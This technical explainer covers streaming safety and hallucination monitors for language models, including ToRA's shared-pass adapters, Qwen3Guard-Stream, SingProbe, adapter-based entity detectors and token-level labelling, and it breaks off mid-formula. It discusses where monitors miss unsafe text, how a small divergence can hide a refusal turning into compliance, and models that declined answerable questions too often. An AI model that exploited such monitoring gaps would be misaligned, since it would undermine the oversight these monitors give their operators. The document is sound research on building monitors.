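*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 28 layers and 8 key-value heads for the 0.6B model, and *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) gives 128 as the head length for the whole Qwen3 series. Each token therefore takes up 2 × 28 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 114,688 bytes. At every step the chip must read the entries of all tokens so far, so an answer of n tokens requires it to read about n²/2 entries in total:

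| Tokens written | Size of the cache at the end | Total read from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 115 MB | 57 GB |
| 2,000 | 229 MB | 229 GB |
| 4,000 | 459 MB | 918 GB |

Doubling the sequence length doubles both the memory the cache uses and the amount read per token, which determines how long each step takes. The total amount read quadruples. A monitor with its own cache in every layer would double all of these amounts. In the experiment that compared the two caches, the private cache raised memory traffic per token by 9% to 59%, and the shared cache raised it by less than 0.6%.

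### Counting the weights

A feed-forward block in Qwen3 contains three matrices. Two of them, called gate and up, expand the vector, and the third, called down, shrinks it again:

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), and then y = W_down h

SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists 3,072 as the expanded length for Qwen3-0.6B. Each matrix gets an adapter of rank 8, so the count is:

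- one adapter: 8 × (1,024 + 3,072) = 32,768 weights
- three adapters in each of 14 layers: 3 × 14 × 32,768 = 1,376,256
- the classification head, with one inner layer of 1,024 units: 1,024 × 1,024 + 1,024 for the inner layer and 2 × 1,024 + 2 for the two outputs, or 1,051,650

The total is 2,427,906, or 2.43 million, about 0.4% of the base model. More than 40% of it is in the head.

### Reading each weight once for both paths

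The plan saves time only if the chip fetches each shared weight once and uses it for both paths. None of the obvious ways to run the two paths is good enough. Running them one after the other, or merging the adapters into a second copy of the weights, means reading the weights above the branch twice. Batching the two paths' vectors and passing them to cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard matrix library, reads the shared weights once but leaves the adapters as many small separate operations.

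Zibakhsh and colleagues therefore wrote two GPU kernels, the small programs that a graphics chip runs for each operation. Both kernels handle two rows at a time, x₀ for the base model and x₁ for the monitor:

y₀ = Wx₀

y₁ = Wx₁ + sB(Ax₁)

The chip loads a small tile of W, multiplies it by both vectors, and adds the results to two separate running totals. It builds up Ax₁ in the same loop. After the last tile, it adds the adapter's contribution only to y₁. The only weights it has to read besides W are A and B. For a 1,024 by 3,072 matrix, these add 32,768 weights to W's 3,145,728, or 1.04%.

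One kernel does the gate and up multiplications together, applies SiLU, and starts the adapter computation for the down matrix while the results are still on the chip. The other kernel completes the down multiplication. A feed-forward block therefore takes two kernel launches for both paths, whereas cuBLAS needs four for the base model alone. In attention, the monitor's query becomes an extra row in the same operation, so the chip also reads each cached key and value once for both paths.

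### Keeping the base model's output the same

A second row can affect the first row's result only through rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Every entry in a matrix product is a long sum, and matrix libraries may split that sum differently depending on the number of rows. Thinking Machines multiplied a row by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows, and got different results for that row.

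Switching on a monitor could therefore alter the last digits of the base model's scores. If two candidate tokens were nearly tied, the model might choose a different one than it would have without the monitor, and the rest of the answer could then differ too.

ToRA avoids this by always running the kernels in their two-row form. The software chooses the kernel settings from the dimensions of the weights and tunes them with two rows, whether the monitor is on or off. When the monitor is off, placeholders replace the adapters, so the additions for the base model's row happen in the same order. Zibakhsh and colleagues found that row bit-for-bit identical with the monitor on and off under every kernel setting they tested.

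The guarantee is slightly weaker for compiled code, which was used for all the latency figures. Compilation rearranges the model's code to run faster. The complete model also gave identical scores without compilation, but with it there were small differences, no bigger than the rounding that compilation itself introduces.

### Accuracy against a streaming guard and a probe

Zibakhsh and colleagues compared ToRA with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model, and SingProbe, a probe. Both can score a response token by token.

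Qwen3Guard-Stream is a complete language model with two classification heads on its final layer. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights. One head classifies the user's prompt, and the other classifies each token of the answer as it arrives. Each gives a risk level (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category of harm. To prevent isolated false alarms, the guard flags an answer only after it classifies two consecutive tokens as controversial or unsafe. The 0.6B version has an average F1 of 79.2 on English responses, compared with 82.0 for a sister model that processes each response in full.

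SingProbe, by contrast, reads the base model's hidden states at a shallow, a middle and a deep layer. A single attention block combines them, and a linear classifier turns the result into ten scores per token. Eight of these concern the intent of the user's request, one the safety of the response and one the risk of hallucination. To judge a response, *SingProbe Technical Report* uses the highest safety score at any token. To judge a prompt, it averages the intent scores over up to 512 tokens of the base model's answer, so this method works only after the model has begun to write. The version for Qwen3-0.6B has 2.23 million weights, nearly as many as ToRA.

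The table gives the results of Zibakhsh and colleagues, with scores out of 100 and memory in MiB (1 MiB is about 1.05 MB). The ToRA scores are averages over three training runs.

| | Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | SingProbe | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on responses, average of 8 benchmarks | 80.4 | 77.6 | 81.4 |
| F1 on prompts, average of 9 benchmarks | 84.6 | 83.0 | 86.3 |
| AUPRC on responses | 89.0 | 86.9 | 89.9 |
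| AUPRC on prompts | 91.7 | 90.8 | 92.0 |
| Added time per token after 512 tokens | 84.3% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Added time per token after 2,000 tokens | 85.9% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Added time per token after 8,000 tokens | 89.3% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Added memory for weights | 1,139 | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Added memory for a cache at 8,000 tokens | 910 | 2.0 | 0 |

ToRA beats the guard on 12 of the 17 benchmarks, but its lead in the averages comes mostly from two of them. On responses, its largest gain is on XSTest, which is designed to expose excessive caution. ToRA scores 91.8 there and the guard 83.8. Without XSTest, ToRA averages 79.9 on responses and the guard 80.0. On prompts, its largest gain is on ExpGuard, where it scores 93.0 and the guard 82.2. Without ExpGuard, its lead on prompts shrinks from 1.7 points to about 0.7. It is safer to conclude that the two are equally accurate, which is still remarkable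 because ToRA adds only 0.4% as many weights as the guard has.

The choice of thresholds also favours ToRA. The researchers picked its thresholds to maximise F1 on validation data from WildGuard and Aegis 2.0, two of the benchmarks, whereas the guard and the probe kept their published rules. On AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, ToRA leads the guard by only 0.9 points on responses and 0.3 on prompts, though the three monitors rank in the same order.

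The training data also differ. ToRA was trained on seven public datasets with about 110,000 labelled prompts and 102,000 labelled responses, and 10 of the 17 benchmarks are the test portions of those datasets. Neither of the other two teams has released its training set, so the researchers couldn't retrain those monitors on ToRA's data or train ToRA on theirs. They reproduced most of the published scores to within a point. ToRA's results also depend partly on the guard, which produced the labels for where unsafe text begins in ToRA's training responses. Most of the benchmarks are in English, so the comparison doesn't reflect the guard's support for 119 languages.

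SingProbe trails ToRA on seven of the eight response benchmarks. The gap on prompts is less certain, because two thirds of it comes from HarmBench, where the researchers used a different version of the data than SingProbe's own report did. In tests on unfinished responses, ToRA performed almost as well as the guard and mostly beat SingProbe.

### What the adapters contribute

SingProbe and ToRA have about the same number of trainable weights, so monitor size can't explain the difference between them. The difference could come from the training data or from the adapters. To separate the two, Zibakhsh and colleagues trained a new probe on ToRA's data. The probe, a small neural network, read the same three layers as SingProbe and learned from a label at the final token only. Its F1 was 72.5 on responses and 81.3 on prompts, compared with 81.5 and 86.7 for ToRA trained in the same way.

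That nine-point gap on responses probably overstates how much adapters help. The new probe also did five points worse than SingProbe itself, which has an attention block to combine evidence across tokens and was trained on different data. ToRA leads SingProbe by 3.8 points.

Letting a probe read more layers doesn't seem to close the gap. *SingProbe Technical Report* describes probes that read one, two, three, five or eight layers of the base model, and their AUC on responses stayed between 0.965 and 0.968.

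A larger base model may make the adapters less necessary. In the Sing Team's own tests, the probe's average F1 on responses rises from 83.6 on Qwen3-0.6B to 85.9 on the 4B model and 86.2 on the 8B model, where it beats the 8B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, which scores 84.9 on the same benchmarks. This fits the LoRA-Guard result on Llama 3.1 8B, where adapters raised AUPRC by only two points over a linear probe. ToRA might also improve with a larger base model, but Zibakhsh and colleagues measured its accuracy only on Qwen3-0.6B, so it is hard to say how much of its lead over the probe would remain on the models people mostly use.

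The size of the adapters hardly matters. Ranks from 4 to 32 gave response F1 scores within 0.9 points of each other, with one training run per rank. Adapting all 28 layers instead of 14 raised the share of unsafe responses caught during writing by one percentage point, but it increased the extra arithmetic from 41% to 84% of the base model's own at a length of 4,000 tokens. For a single user, most of that arithmetic adds almost no time, but a designer with little spare computing capacity would prefer the 14-layer version.

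### Latency and memory

With 2,000 tokens in the cache, the base model alone generates 336 tokens per second on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. It generates 331 with SingProbe, 325 with ToRA and 181 with Qwen3Guard-Stream. Over a 500-token answer, ToRA adds about 50 milliseconds, which few users would notice, and Qwen3Guard-Stream adds about 1.3 seconds.

ToRA's extra time per token stays almost constant, at 105 to 110 microseconds, because a longer cache adds no work for the monitor. The base model slows from roughly 2.6 to 3.9 milliseconds per token as its cache grows, so the monitor's extra time falls as a percentage of the base model's time. The guard's extra time rises from 2.3 to 3.5 milliseconds because it must read its own growing cache. The guard adds somewhat less than 100% to the base model's time, probably because it doesn't need the output head, which scores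 every token in the vocabulary and contains about a quarter of the weights in a model this small.

The guard takes up about 2 GiB of memory at 8,000 tokens, while ToRA takes up 9.3 MiB. ToRA's figure matches 2.43 million weights at four bytes each, so storing them at two bytes each would halve it. SingProbe's attention block does keep a record of earlier tokens, but it takes up only about 256 bytes per token.

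Most of ToRA's speed comes from sharing the weight reads, and the custom kernels provide the rest. The next table shows how much three ways of running the monitor's path, all using the shared cache, slow down an ordinary cuBLAS version of Qwen3-0.6B.

| Method | Added time per token |
|---|---|
| Run the monitor's path separately | about 51% |
| Run both paths as a batch of two with standard routines | 15–21% |
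| Run both paths with the two-row kernels | less than 1% |

The last figure is lower than the 2.8% to 4.0% in the earlier table because the two tables use different baselines. The new kernels make the base model 2.0% to 2.9% faster than cuBLAS does, which offsets most of the monitor's overhead. The higher figures compare ToRA with a base model that already has the faster kernels, so they are a better measure of that overhead. Without custom kernels, the overhead would be closer to 15–21%, still far less than that of an equally large guard.

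That comparison depends on the guard being as large as the model it monitors. If a service instead paired a 0.6B guard with an 8B base model, the guard's weights would add only about 7% to the data the chip reads for each token. Much of ToRA's speed advantage would then disappear, though the guard would still need its own memory.

Zibakhsh and colleagues tested the speed of ToRA on somewhat larger models. On Qwen3-1.7B, ToRA with an untrained adapter added 2.8% to 3.3% to the time per token, compared with 14% to 17% for standard batching. In tests of single feed-forward layers from models of up to 8B parameters, the new kernels ran both paths 3% to 14% faster than cuBLAS ran the base model's path alone. Nobody has yet timed a complete 8B model with ToRA, or several such monitors running at once.

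All these timings are from one type of GPU with a single user. Other techniques use the same idle arithmetic capacity as the monitor. Speculative decoding, for instance, speeds up generation by having the model check several guessed tokens in one pass, which leaves less capacity for a monitor. Serving more users at once has a similar effect. *How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?* (2026) estimates that the number of extra rows a feed-forward layer can process with almost no added time falls in inverse proportion to the batch size.

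## Adapters that stay on while the model writes

In the hallucination detectors of Obeso and colleagues, the adapter stays on for every token, and a single pass both scores the text and continues it. These detectors don't need the custom kernels and idle arithmetic capacity that ToRA needs to keep its monitor from changing the text, but their adapter also affects what the model writes.

These detectors look for invented entities in factual answers, such as a court case that never happened or a wrong date.

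### One pass for writing and judging

The head has the same formula as a linear probe, applied to the hidden state h_i of token i at one late layer:

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

The result p_i is the estimated probability that token i belongs to an invented entity. The head reads the layer at 95% of the model's depth, rounded down, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Every layer before the head can have an adapter, and training adjusts the adapters together with w and b.

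When the model processes token i, the forward pass first produces h_i, which gives the score. It then continues through the last few layers to the output head, which computes the logits for token i + 1. Those last layers have no adapters, but the adapters in earlier layers have changed their input, so the logits change too.

The KV cache needs no special treatment, because only the adapted model writes and reads it. The adapters can store evidence in one token's keys and values and use it at a later token, which ToRA's monitor cannot do. Because the adapters already affect the text, an engineer can merge them into the weights, so that the head is the only extra computation.

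The design is less flexible in other ways. Two such monitors can't simply run in the same pass, because each would change the hidden states that the other was trained to read. If an operator switches the adapters off in the middle of a conversation, the cache still contains keys and values that the original model would not have produced.

### A loss with two parts

To limit the changes in behaviour, Obeso and colleagues train with a weighted sum:

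total loss = (1 − λ) × detection loss + λ × preservation loss

The detection loss compares the scores with per-token labels, which a later section describes. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. A linear probe doesn't change the model, so its λ is always 0.

The researchers tried two preservation losses. One is the ordinary next-token loss, which trains the adapted model to predict the training texts. The other is the KL divergence between the adapted and original models' predictions, which directly penalises any difference between them.

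The training texts are fixed, so the adapters can reduce the detection loss only by making invented and genuine entities easier to tell apart in the hidden states. Making the model invent less would not lower this loss, so any change in how often it invents things is a side effect.

### Results on LongFact and TriviaQA

Obeso and colleagues trained the detectors for their two main models on about 25,000 labelled responses from five models. Training the 8B model's detector took less than two hours on one H100. They tested the detectors on responses to 1,000 prompts from LongFact, which asks for long, detailed answers, and on short answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

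They compared the detectors with three measures of the model's uncertainty. Perplexity is high when the model gives a low probability to the token it chooses. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Semantic entropy requires sampling ten alternative continuations, grouping them by meaning and measuring how evenly they spread over the groups. In the table, recall is the share of invented entities caught when the monitor wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones.

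| | 8B: AUC | 8B: recall | 70B: AUC | 70B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LongFact** | | | | |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 36% | 0.706 | 30% |
| Entropy | 0.742 | 29% | 0.712 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 27% | 0.714 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 59% | 0.867 | 65% |
| Adapter monitor | 0.894 | 68% | 0.905 | 72% |
| **TriviaQA** | | | | |
| Perplexity | 0.902 | 75% | 0.812 | 50% |
| Entropy | 0.938 | 86% | 0.842 | 55% |
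| Semantic entropy | 0.910 | 75% | 0.810 | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.918 | 76% | 0.948 | 86% |
| Adapter monitor | 0.965 | 91% | 0.983 | 95% |

On LongFact, training a probe without adapters gives most of the improvement over the uncertainty measures, and the adapters add about four points of AUC. The adapters gave a similar gain, between four and six points, on three other models (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B) with only 2,000 training responses each.

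Uncertainty measures probably do worse on long answers because uncertainty can be high whenever several true things could come next. A biography could continue with a birthplace, a school or a prize. A trivia question has one answer, so high uncertainty is a better sign of a wrong answer, and plain entropy outperforms the linear probe on these questions for the 8B model.

The TriviaQA scores are also higher than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. This removes the borderline cases, where a detector would make most of its mistakes.

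The best LongFact result still leaves more than a quarter of the invented entities undetected. A long answer can contain dozens of entities, so a 10% false positive rate would produce several false alarms in a typical answer. Obeso and colleagues consider their detectors too unreliable for production use.

### The price in changed behaviour

The results above come from adapters trained with the next-token loss at λ = 0.01, a setting that protected the model's behaviour poorly. Obeso and colleagues compared several settings on Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answer to the original's on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult user requests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

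| Monitor | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no preservation loss | 0.1048 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, next-token loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.0502 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, next-token loss, λ = 0.5 | 0.0610 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| Adapters, KL loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.0506 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
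| Adapters, KL loss, λ = 0.5 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Without a preservation loss, the model scores 7.5 points lower on MMLU and loses nearly two thirds of the comparisons. With the KL loss at λ = 0.5, both measures return to about the original level, and the monitor keeps 90% of the adapters' AUC gain over the linear probe. The damage was therefore mostly avoidable, and it occurred because no loss term limited the adapters' drift.

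The next-token loss is a weaker constraint because it rewards the model for predicting the tokens in the training texts, some of which other models wrote, rather than for keeping its own probabilities. Raising the weight of this loss from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the KL divergence.

The 52.8% win rate is less than three points above 50%, a difference that is probably noise rather than an improvement from the adapters. As λ approaches 1, training puts almost no pressure on the adapters to change anything, so the win rate should approach 50%. In the experiments it was 53.3% at λ = 0.9 and 46.3% at λ = 0.9999. The reported margins of error, about two points, account for random variation in the set of comparisons but not in training or in generating the answers.

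This evidence has two gaps. The trade-off figures cover only the 8B model, so we don't know how much the adapters changed the 70B model's behaviour to reach an AUC of 0.905. The detection scores also come from text written by the original models. In use, the adapted model would write the text, and if the adapters changed its writing much, the monitor would be judging a kind of text it hadn't been tested on. The KL loss at λ = 0.5 reduces this mismatch, which is another reason to prefer it.

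### What a small average divergence can hide

At each position in a text, both models assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. For token v, let P(v) be the adapted model's probability and Q(v) the original's. The KL divergence at that position is

D = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v)), summed over all tokens v

D is the average of log(P/Q) over the tokens that the adapted model would choose. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the adapted model assigns more probability to tokens that were unlikely under the original. Obeso and colleagues used the original model to answer 750 Arena-Hard prompts and averaged D over the tokens of those answers.

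Suppose the original model gives each of two tokens a probability of 50%. If the adapters shift this to 55/45, D is about 0.005, which is close to the value measured with the KL loss at λ = 0.5. A shift to 72/28 gives a D of about 0.10, close to the value measured with no preservation loss. Both comparisons assume that the change is spread evenly over all tokens.

D need not be spread evenly across tokens. If the adapters raise a token's probability from 1% to 99%, D at that position is 4.5. One such reversal in every thousand tokens, with no change anywhere else, gives an average of 0.0045, just below the measured 0.0046. That would be an average of one reversal for every two 500-token answers, and a single changed token can turn a refusal into an acceptance or alter the dose of a drug. The benchmark scores make frequent damage of this kind unlikely, but they could easily miss damage confined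 to a few types of request.

The average also covers only the prompts in the test. If requests for help with a weapon make up a tiny share of them, the model's refusals could weaken with hardly any effect on the average. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) combines adapters, a probe loss and a KL penalty, much like the hallucination detectors, but uses the probe loss to make the model less harmful or dishonest. The penalty applies to a fixed pool of harmless exchanges, so it preserves ordinary answers while the model's behaviour changes elsewhere. The method depends on those changes, but they would be a hazard in a monitor.

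The measurement is also limited because it used answers written by the original model. Once the adapted model generates a different token, it continues from text that the test didn't include.

On the 8B model, average divergence was also a poor guide to quality. The KL loss at λ = 0.01 halved the divergence compared with no preservation loss, but the win rate did not recover. The next-token loss at λ = 0.5 left a higher divergence (0.061 against 0.051), yet the model won 47% of its comparisons instead of 33%. An operator who wants to keep a particular behaviour, such as refusing certain requests, should therefore test it directly with the adapters on and off. The largest single-token divergences are also worth inspecting, because the average hides them.

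### Models that became more cautious

Some of the changes looked like improvements. Obeso and colleagues noticed that certain adapters made the model more likely to admit uncertainty, although the training did not target this. The original Llama 3.3 70B confidently gave the wrong name for a referee. The adapted model also gave a wrong name, but added that it could not confirm it. Asked to solve the anagram "O UGLY NINE", the original answered "Lynyrd Skynyrd", which doesn't fit the letters, while the adapted model said that it couldn't solve it. In an answer about collagen for arthritis, the adapted 8B model cited studies, then wrote in the reference list that it could not find them.

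These are a few chosen examples, and the researchers call the observation anecdotal. They saw the effect only with little regularisation and with the monitor's head on the last layer, not at 95% of the depth. This is possibly because the model's output head reads the same vector as the monitor there. If the adapters mark an invented entity clearly in that vector, the model could also use the mark when choosing the next word.

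Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) set out to produce this side effect in *RAGognizer*. They work on answers that should rely only on documents in the prompt, and count anything the documents don't support as a hallucination. Their rank-32 adapters cover all the model's layers, and the head, a small neural network, reads the middle layer. The training loss is the equally weighted sum of the next-token loss and the detection loss, with no term to keep the model close to the original.

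In half of their test questions, the documents don't contain the answer, so an ideal model would decline 50% of the time. The results for Llama 2 7B, an older model, changed greatly:

| Llama 2 7B | Original | Trained on reference answers only | Trained with the detection head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with hallucinations | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.3% |
| Questions declined | 23.0% | 66.6% | 45.2% |

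The detection loss appears to have caused most of the improvement, since training on reference answers alone made the model decline to answer too often and still left many hallucinations. The detection loss also raised the middle layer's AUC for separating hallucinated and supported tokens from 0.789 to 0.896.

The benefit was much smaller for Qwen3-4B, a newer model that already handled these questions well. Its hallucination rate fell from 5.6% to 3.6%. Ridder and colleagues also didn't check whether the adapted models got worse at unrelated tasks, as Llama 3.1 8B did with unregularised adapters.

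The experiments suggest that detection and writing can share one set of adapters with little loss in detection performance. On Qwen3-4B, the shared version reached an AUC of 0.927. Removing the ability to write and training only for detection raised this to 0.931, and moving the head to the last layer raised it to 0.937.

Ridder and colleagues also tested an older detector from Obeso's team on three sets of document-based answers. Its average AUC for single tokens was 0.72, compared with 0.87 for their own detector. The comparison favors Ridder's detector because one of the three sets came from the same source as its training data, and Obeso's was trained to check answers against general knowledge rather than documents. On HDM-Bench, which neither team trained on, the two were nearly equal at 0.77 and 0.76.

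### Whether a better probe would do

The adapters' advantage over a linear probe might come simply from having more trainable weights. If so, a designer could use a larger probe on the frozen model instead, without changing the text the model generates.

More adapter training doesn't reliably improve detection by itself. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary adapters to answer questions, with no detection loss, and then fitted linear probes to the hidden states. The probes sometimes did better and sometimes worse. Hidden states seem to become easier to read when training aims at that, not merely because the model has adapted to the task.

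The evidence for larger probes is mixed. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained probes on a frozen Qwen 2.5 7B using the LongFact labels from Obeso's team. They report an AUC of 0.953 for a small neural network and 0.902 for a linear probe. These scores are for tokens instead of entities, so they can't be compared directly with the adapter results. They are also somewhat suspect because every row of the results lists identical figures for AUC and accuracy, which measure different things. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports a difference of at most 0.01 in AUC between the two kinds of probe across all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

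In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used more complex probes and more data, labelling about five million entities in answers from Gemma 3 12B. One probe, a four-layer transformer, finds entities as the text appears. A second uses attention to combine hidden states from two of the model's layers across the whole entity, and estimates whether the entity is invented. Both read a frozen copy of the model. Waiting until an entity is complete delays the alarm by a few tokens but gives the second probe more information than a single hidden state would.

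The position of the probe may matter as much as its size. In the work on quantised models, the signal in Llama 3.1 8B was strongest near layer 14 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Liang and Wang found layer 22 best for the same model. Obeso's team placed the linear probe at layer 30, like the adapter monitor's head. A late layer suits adapters because they can change the hidden states in all the layers before it, but a probe on a frozen model can't change them. Part of the four-point gap on LongFact may therefore come from reading the frozen model at the wrong layer, and a linear probe at a better layer could close that part of the gap without changing the generated text.

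## Training labels for unfinished text, and the threshold for an alarm

Most safety datasets give each response one label, which applies to the finished text. A monitor trained only on such labels can be accurate on complete responses but miss most unsafe ones while the base model is still generating them. Zibakhsh and colleagues trained a version of ToRA, their monitor that shares the base model's decoding step, with a single label at the last token of each response. Its F1 on complete responses was about 81.5, the same as the final version's. But when it scored unsafe responses token by token, at a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, it caught only 19.9% of them. The final version, which was also trained on labels inside the responses, caught 83.5%.

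Training only at the last token does not constrain the scores at earlier tokens. But a streaming monitor raises a false alarm if any score in a safe response reaches the threshold. If the earlier scores sometimes jump on harmless text, the operator has to raise the threshold, and many unsafe responses will then never reach it. This probably explains most of the drop.

Copying the response's label to all its tokens creates a different problem, because unsafe responses often begin harmlessly. In an example from *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the answer to a question about self-poisoning opens with facts about carbon monoxide that could come from a safety leaflet, and only the second sentence is unsafe. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of the sentences in about 12,700 harmful responses to harmful prompts were themselves harmful. Copied labels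 would be wrong for the rest, which is more than half. Training on them would also reward a monitor for reacting to the prompt, since a harmful request predicts the label before the answer has begun.

### Locating the onset

ToRA's training adds labels at 128 randomly chosen positions in each response. In a safe response, all of them are 0. In an unsafe one, a second model, called the teacher, locates the onset, and the labels are 0 before it and 1 from there on. If a 500-token response turns unsafe at token 126, about 32 of the labels are 0 and 96 are 1. The 128 labels have the same total weight in the loss as the one at the last token, so the monitor still learns to judge complete responses.

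The teacher is the 0.6B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, and the onset is the first token in the earliest consecutive pair that it classifies as unsafe or controversial. It found an onset in 88.4% of the unsafe training responses. For the other 11.6%, Zibakhsh and colleagues labelled all the sampled positions 0 and kept the unsafe label at the last token. This cautious choice never marks a harmless opening as unsafe. But if one of these responses was unsafe from the first sentence, nearly all its labels are wrong, and they train ToRA not to raise an alarm on the kind of text that the teacher misses.

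In a single pilot run without the teacher's onsets, ToRA still detected 85.0% of unsafe responses at the 5% budget, but the median delay after the onset was 25 tokens instead of 5. So the onsets mainly made detection faster.

The teacher's own training labels came from other models. The Qwen team cut each unsafe response off at every token in turn and had several language models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate for the onset. This test alone would often place the onset too early, since a model may continue harmfully from almost any opening once it has seen a harmful prompt. A large Qwen3 model therefore also judged the text up to that token, with instructions not to guess what came next. The first token that passed both tests became the onset.

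Qwen3Guard-Stream is thus both ToRA's teacher and the guard model it is compared with. When the two perform about equally well, this may be partly because ToRA learned the guard's timing. The comparison is only partly circular, because the datasets' own labels determined which training responses were unsafe, and humans marked the onsets in the main streaming test.

### Cheaper ways to label tokens

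Generating and judging many continuations for every token takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues used a simpler rule to build FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts with responses. A language model labelled each sentence, and the researchers then marked the nouns, verbs and other content words in harmful sentences as harmful. They had first tried asking a strong model to pick out the harmful words, and comparing the probabilities that an aligned and an uncensored model gave to each word, but neither method gave reasonable labels. According to *SingProbe Technical Report*, a manual inspection found substantial noise in the FineHarm labels. A word such as "mix" or "heat" is harmful only in context, so it is hard to label consistently by itself.

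SingProbe's training uses only response-level labels, and the loss determines which tokens they affect most. Each token's share of the loss is

weight_t = softmax(β p_t / T), taken over all tokens of the response

Here p_t is the probe's current estimate of the probability that the text is unsafe, and T is a constant that controls how sharply the weights differ. The factor β grows from 0 to 1 as the probe's estimates spread out. Early in training the estimates are similar, so every token counts equally. Later, the highest-scoring tokens dominate the loss. In an unsafe response, these are mostly in the harmful passages, so the harmless opening has little effect. In a safe response, they are the tokens most likely to cause false alarms, and training lowers their scores.

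The Sing Team compared this with equal weights on the same base model and data. Across three streaming benchmarks, the average AUC for single tokens rose from 0.923 with equal weights to 0.948. A simpler weighting, their reproduction of a method from Anthropic, also reached 0.948. A monitor can learn a good deal about timing from response-level labels if the loss weights tokens differently. Nobody has trained the same adapter monitor with both kinds of label, so it isn't clear how much the teacher's onsets would add.

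### Labels for invented entities

A hallucination monitor needs training labels that mark which words are false. Obeso and colleagues labeled entities because these have clear boundaries in the text. Older fact-checking systems split a response into claims and rephrase them, which makes it hard to trace an error back to particular tokens.

The researchers gave each response to Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. The model extracted the entities, searched for evidence and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Entities with either of the last two labels counted as invented, so a true but obscure fact could be labelled wrongly. The software discarded any entity that it couldn't match to the original text, in case Claude had made it up.

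Two audits measured the quality of these labels. In the first, a human checked 50 randomly chosen entities with a web search and agreed with the model's label for 84% of them. Because the sample was so small, the true agreement rate could be from about 71% to 92%.

For the second audit, the researchers had a language model rephrase 100 Wikipedia passages and insert 904 factual mistakes. The annotation pipeline found 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It gave the right label to every passage it extracted that contained a planted error, so the 175 misses were errors it never extracted for checking.

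The false positives may matter more. Suppose a response contains 100 entities, 20 of them invented. At the audited rates, the pipeline would flag about 16 of the invented entities and 13 of the 80 genuine ones, so nearly half of its "invented" labels would be wrong. The same pipeline labelled the test responses, so some of the monitor's apparent mistakes are probably labelling errors. A monitor could also score well by learning the annotator's biases. Relabelling 224 test responses with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, raised the measured AUC by only about 0.01, but the two annotating models come from the same company and may share biases.

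### From every token to the highest-scoring one

Even a correct label usually covers more text than the error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. The labelled entities have a median length of 5 tokens, and one in ten is longer than about 13, often because the error is a false relationship between real things. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

detection loss = (1 − ω) × Σ w_i BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω × Σ BCE(y_s, max p_i)

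BCE is binary cross-entropy. The first sum covers all tokens i. The label y_i is 1 inside an invented entity and 0 elsewhere. The weight w_i is 10 inside any labelled entity and 1 outside, because most tokens belong to no entity. The second sum covers the entities s and uses only the highest score in each.

Suppose the four tokens of an invented date score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Before weighting, the first loss is 3 × 2.30 + 0.11 = 7.0, nearly all from three tokens that may be harmless. Training to reduce it would raise the scores of words like "born", which also appear in true statements. The second loss is 0.11, because it uses only the highest score. For a genuine entity, the second loss is low only if all the tokens score low.

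During training, ω increases gradually from 0 to 1. Starting with the second loss alone would be risky, because it provides a training signal for only one token per entity, and an untrained monitor would pick that token more or less at random.

By the end of training, when ω is 1, tokens outside the entities no longer affect the detection loss. The published detection rates for long answers also count only scores inside labelled entities. A live monitor has no labels showing where the entities are, so an operator would have to check separately how often it raises an alarm in the text between them.

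### How false alarms add up

The simplest way to turn token scores into an alarm is to stop at the first score that reaches the threshold. This is the same as judging the response by its highest score, and it makes long responses more likely to trigger a false alarm. If each of n tokens in a safe response has an independent probability p of crossing the threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm is

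1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

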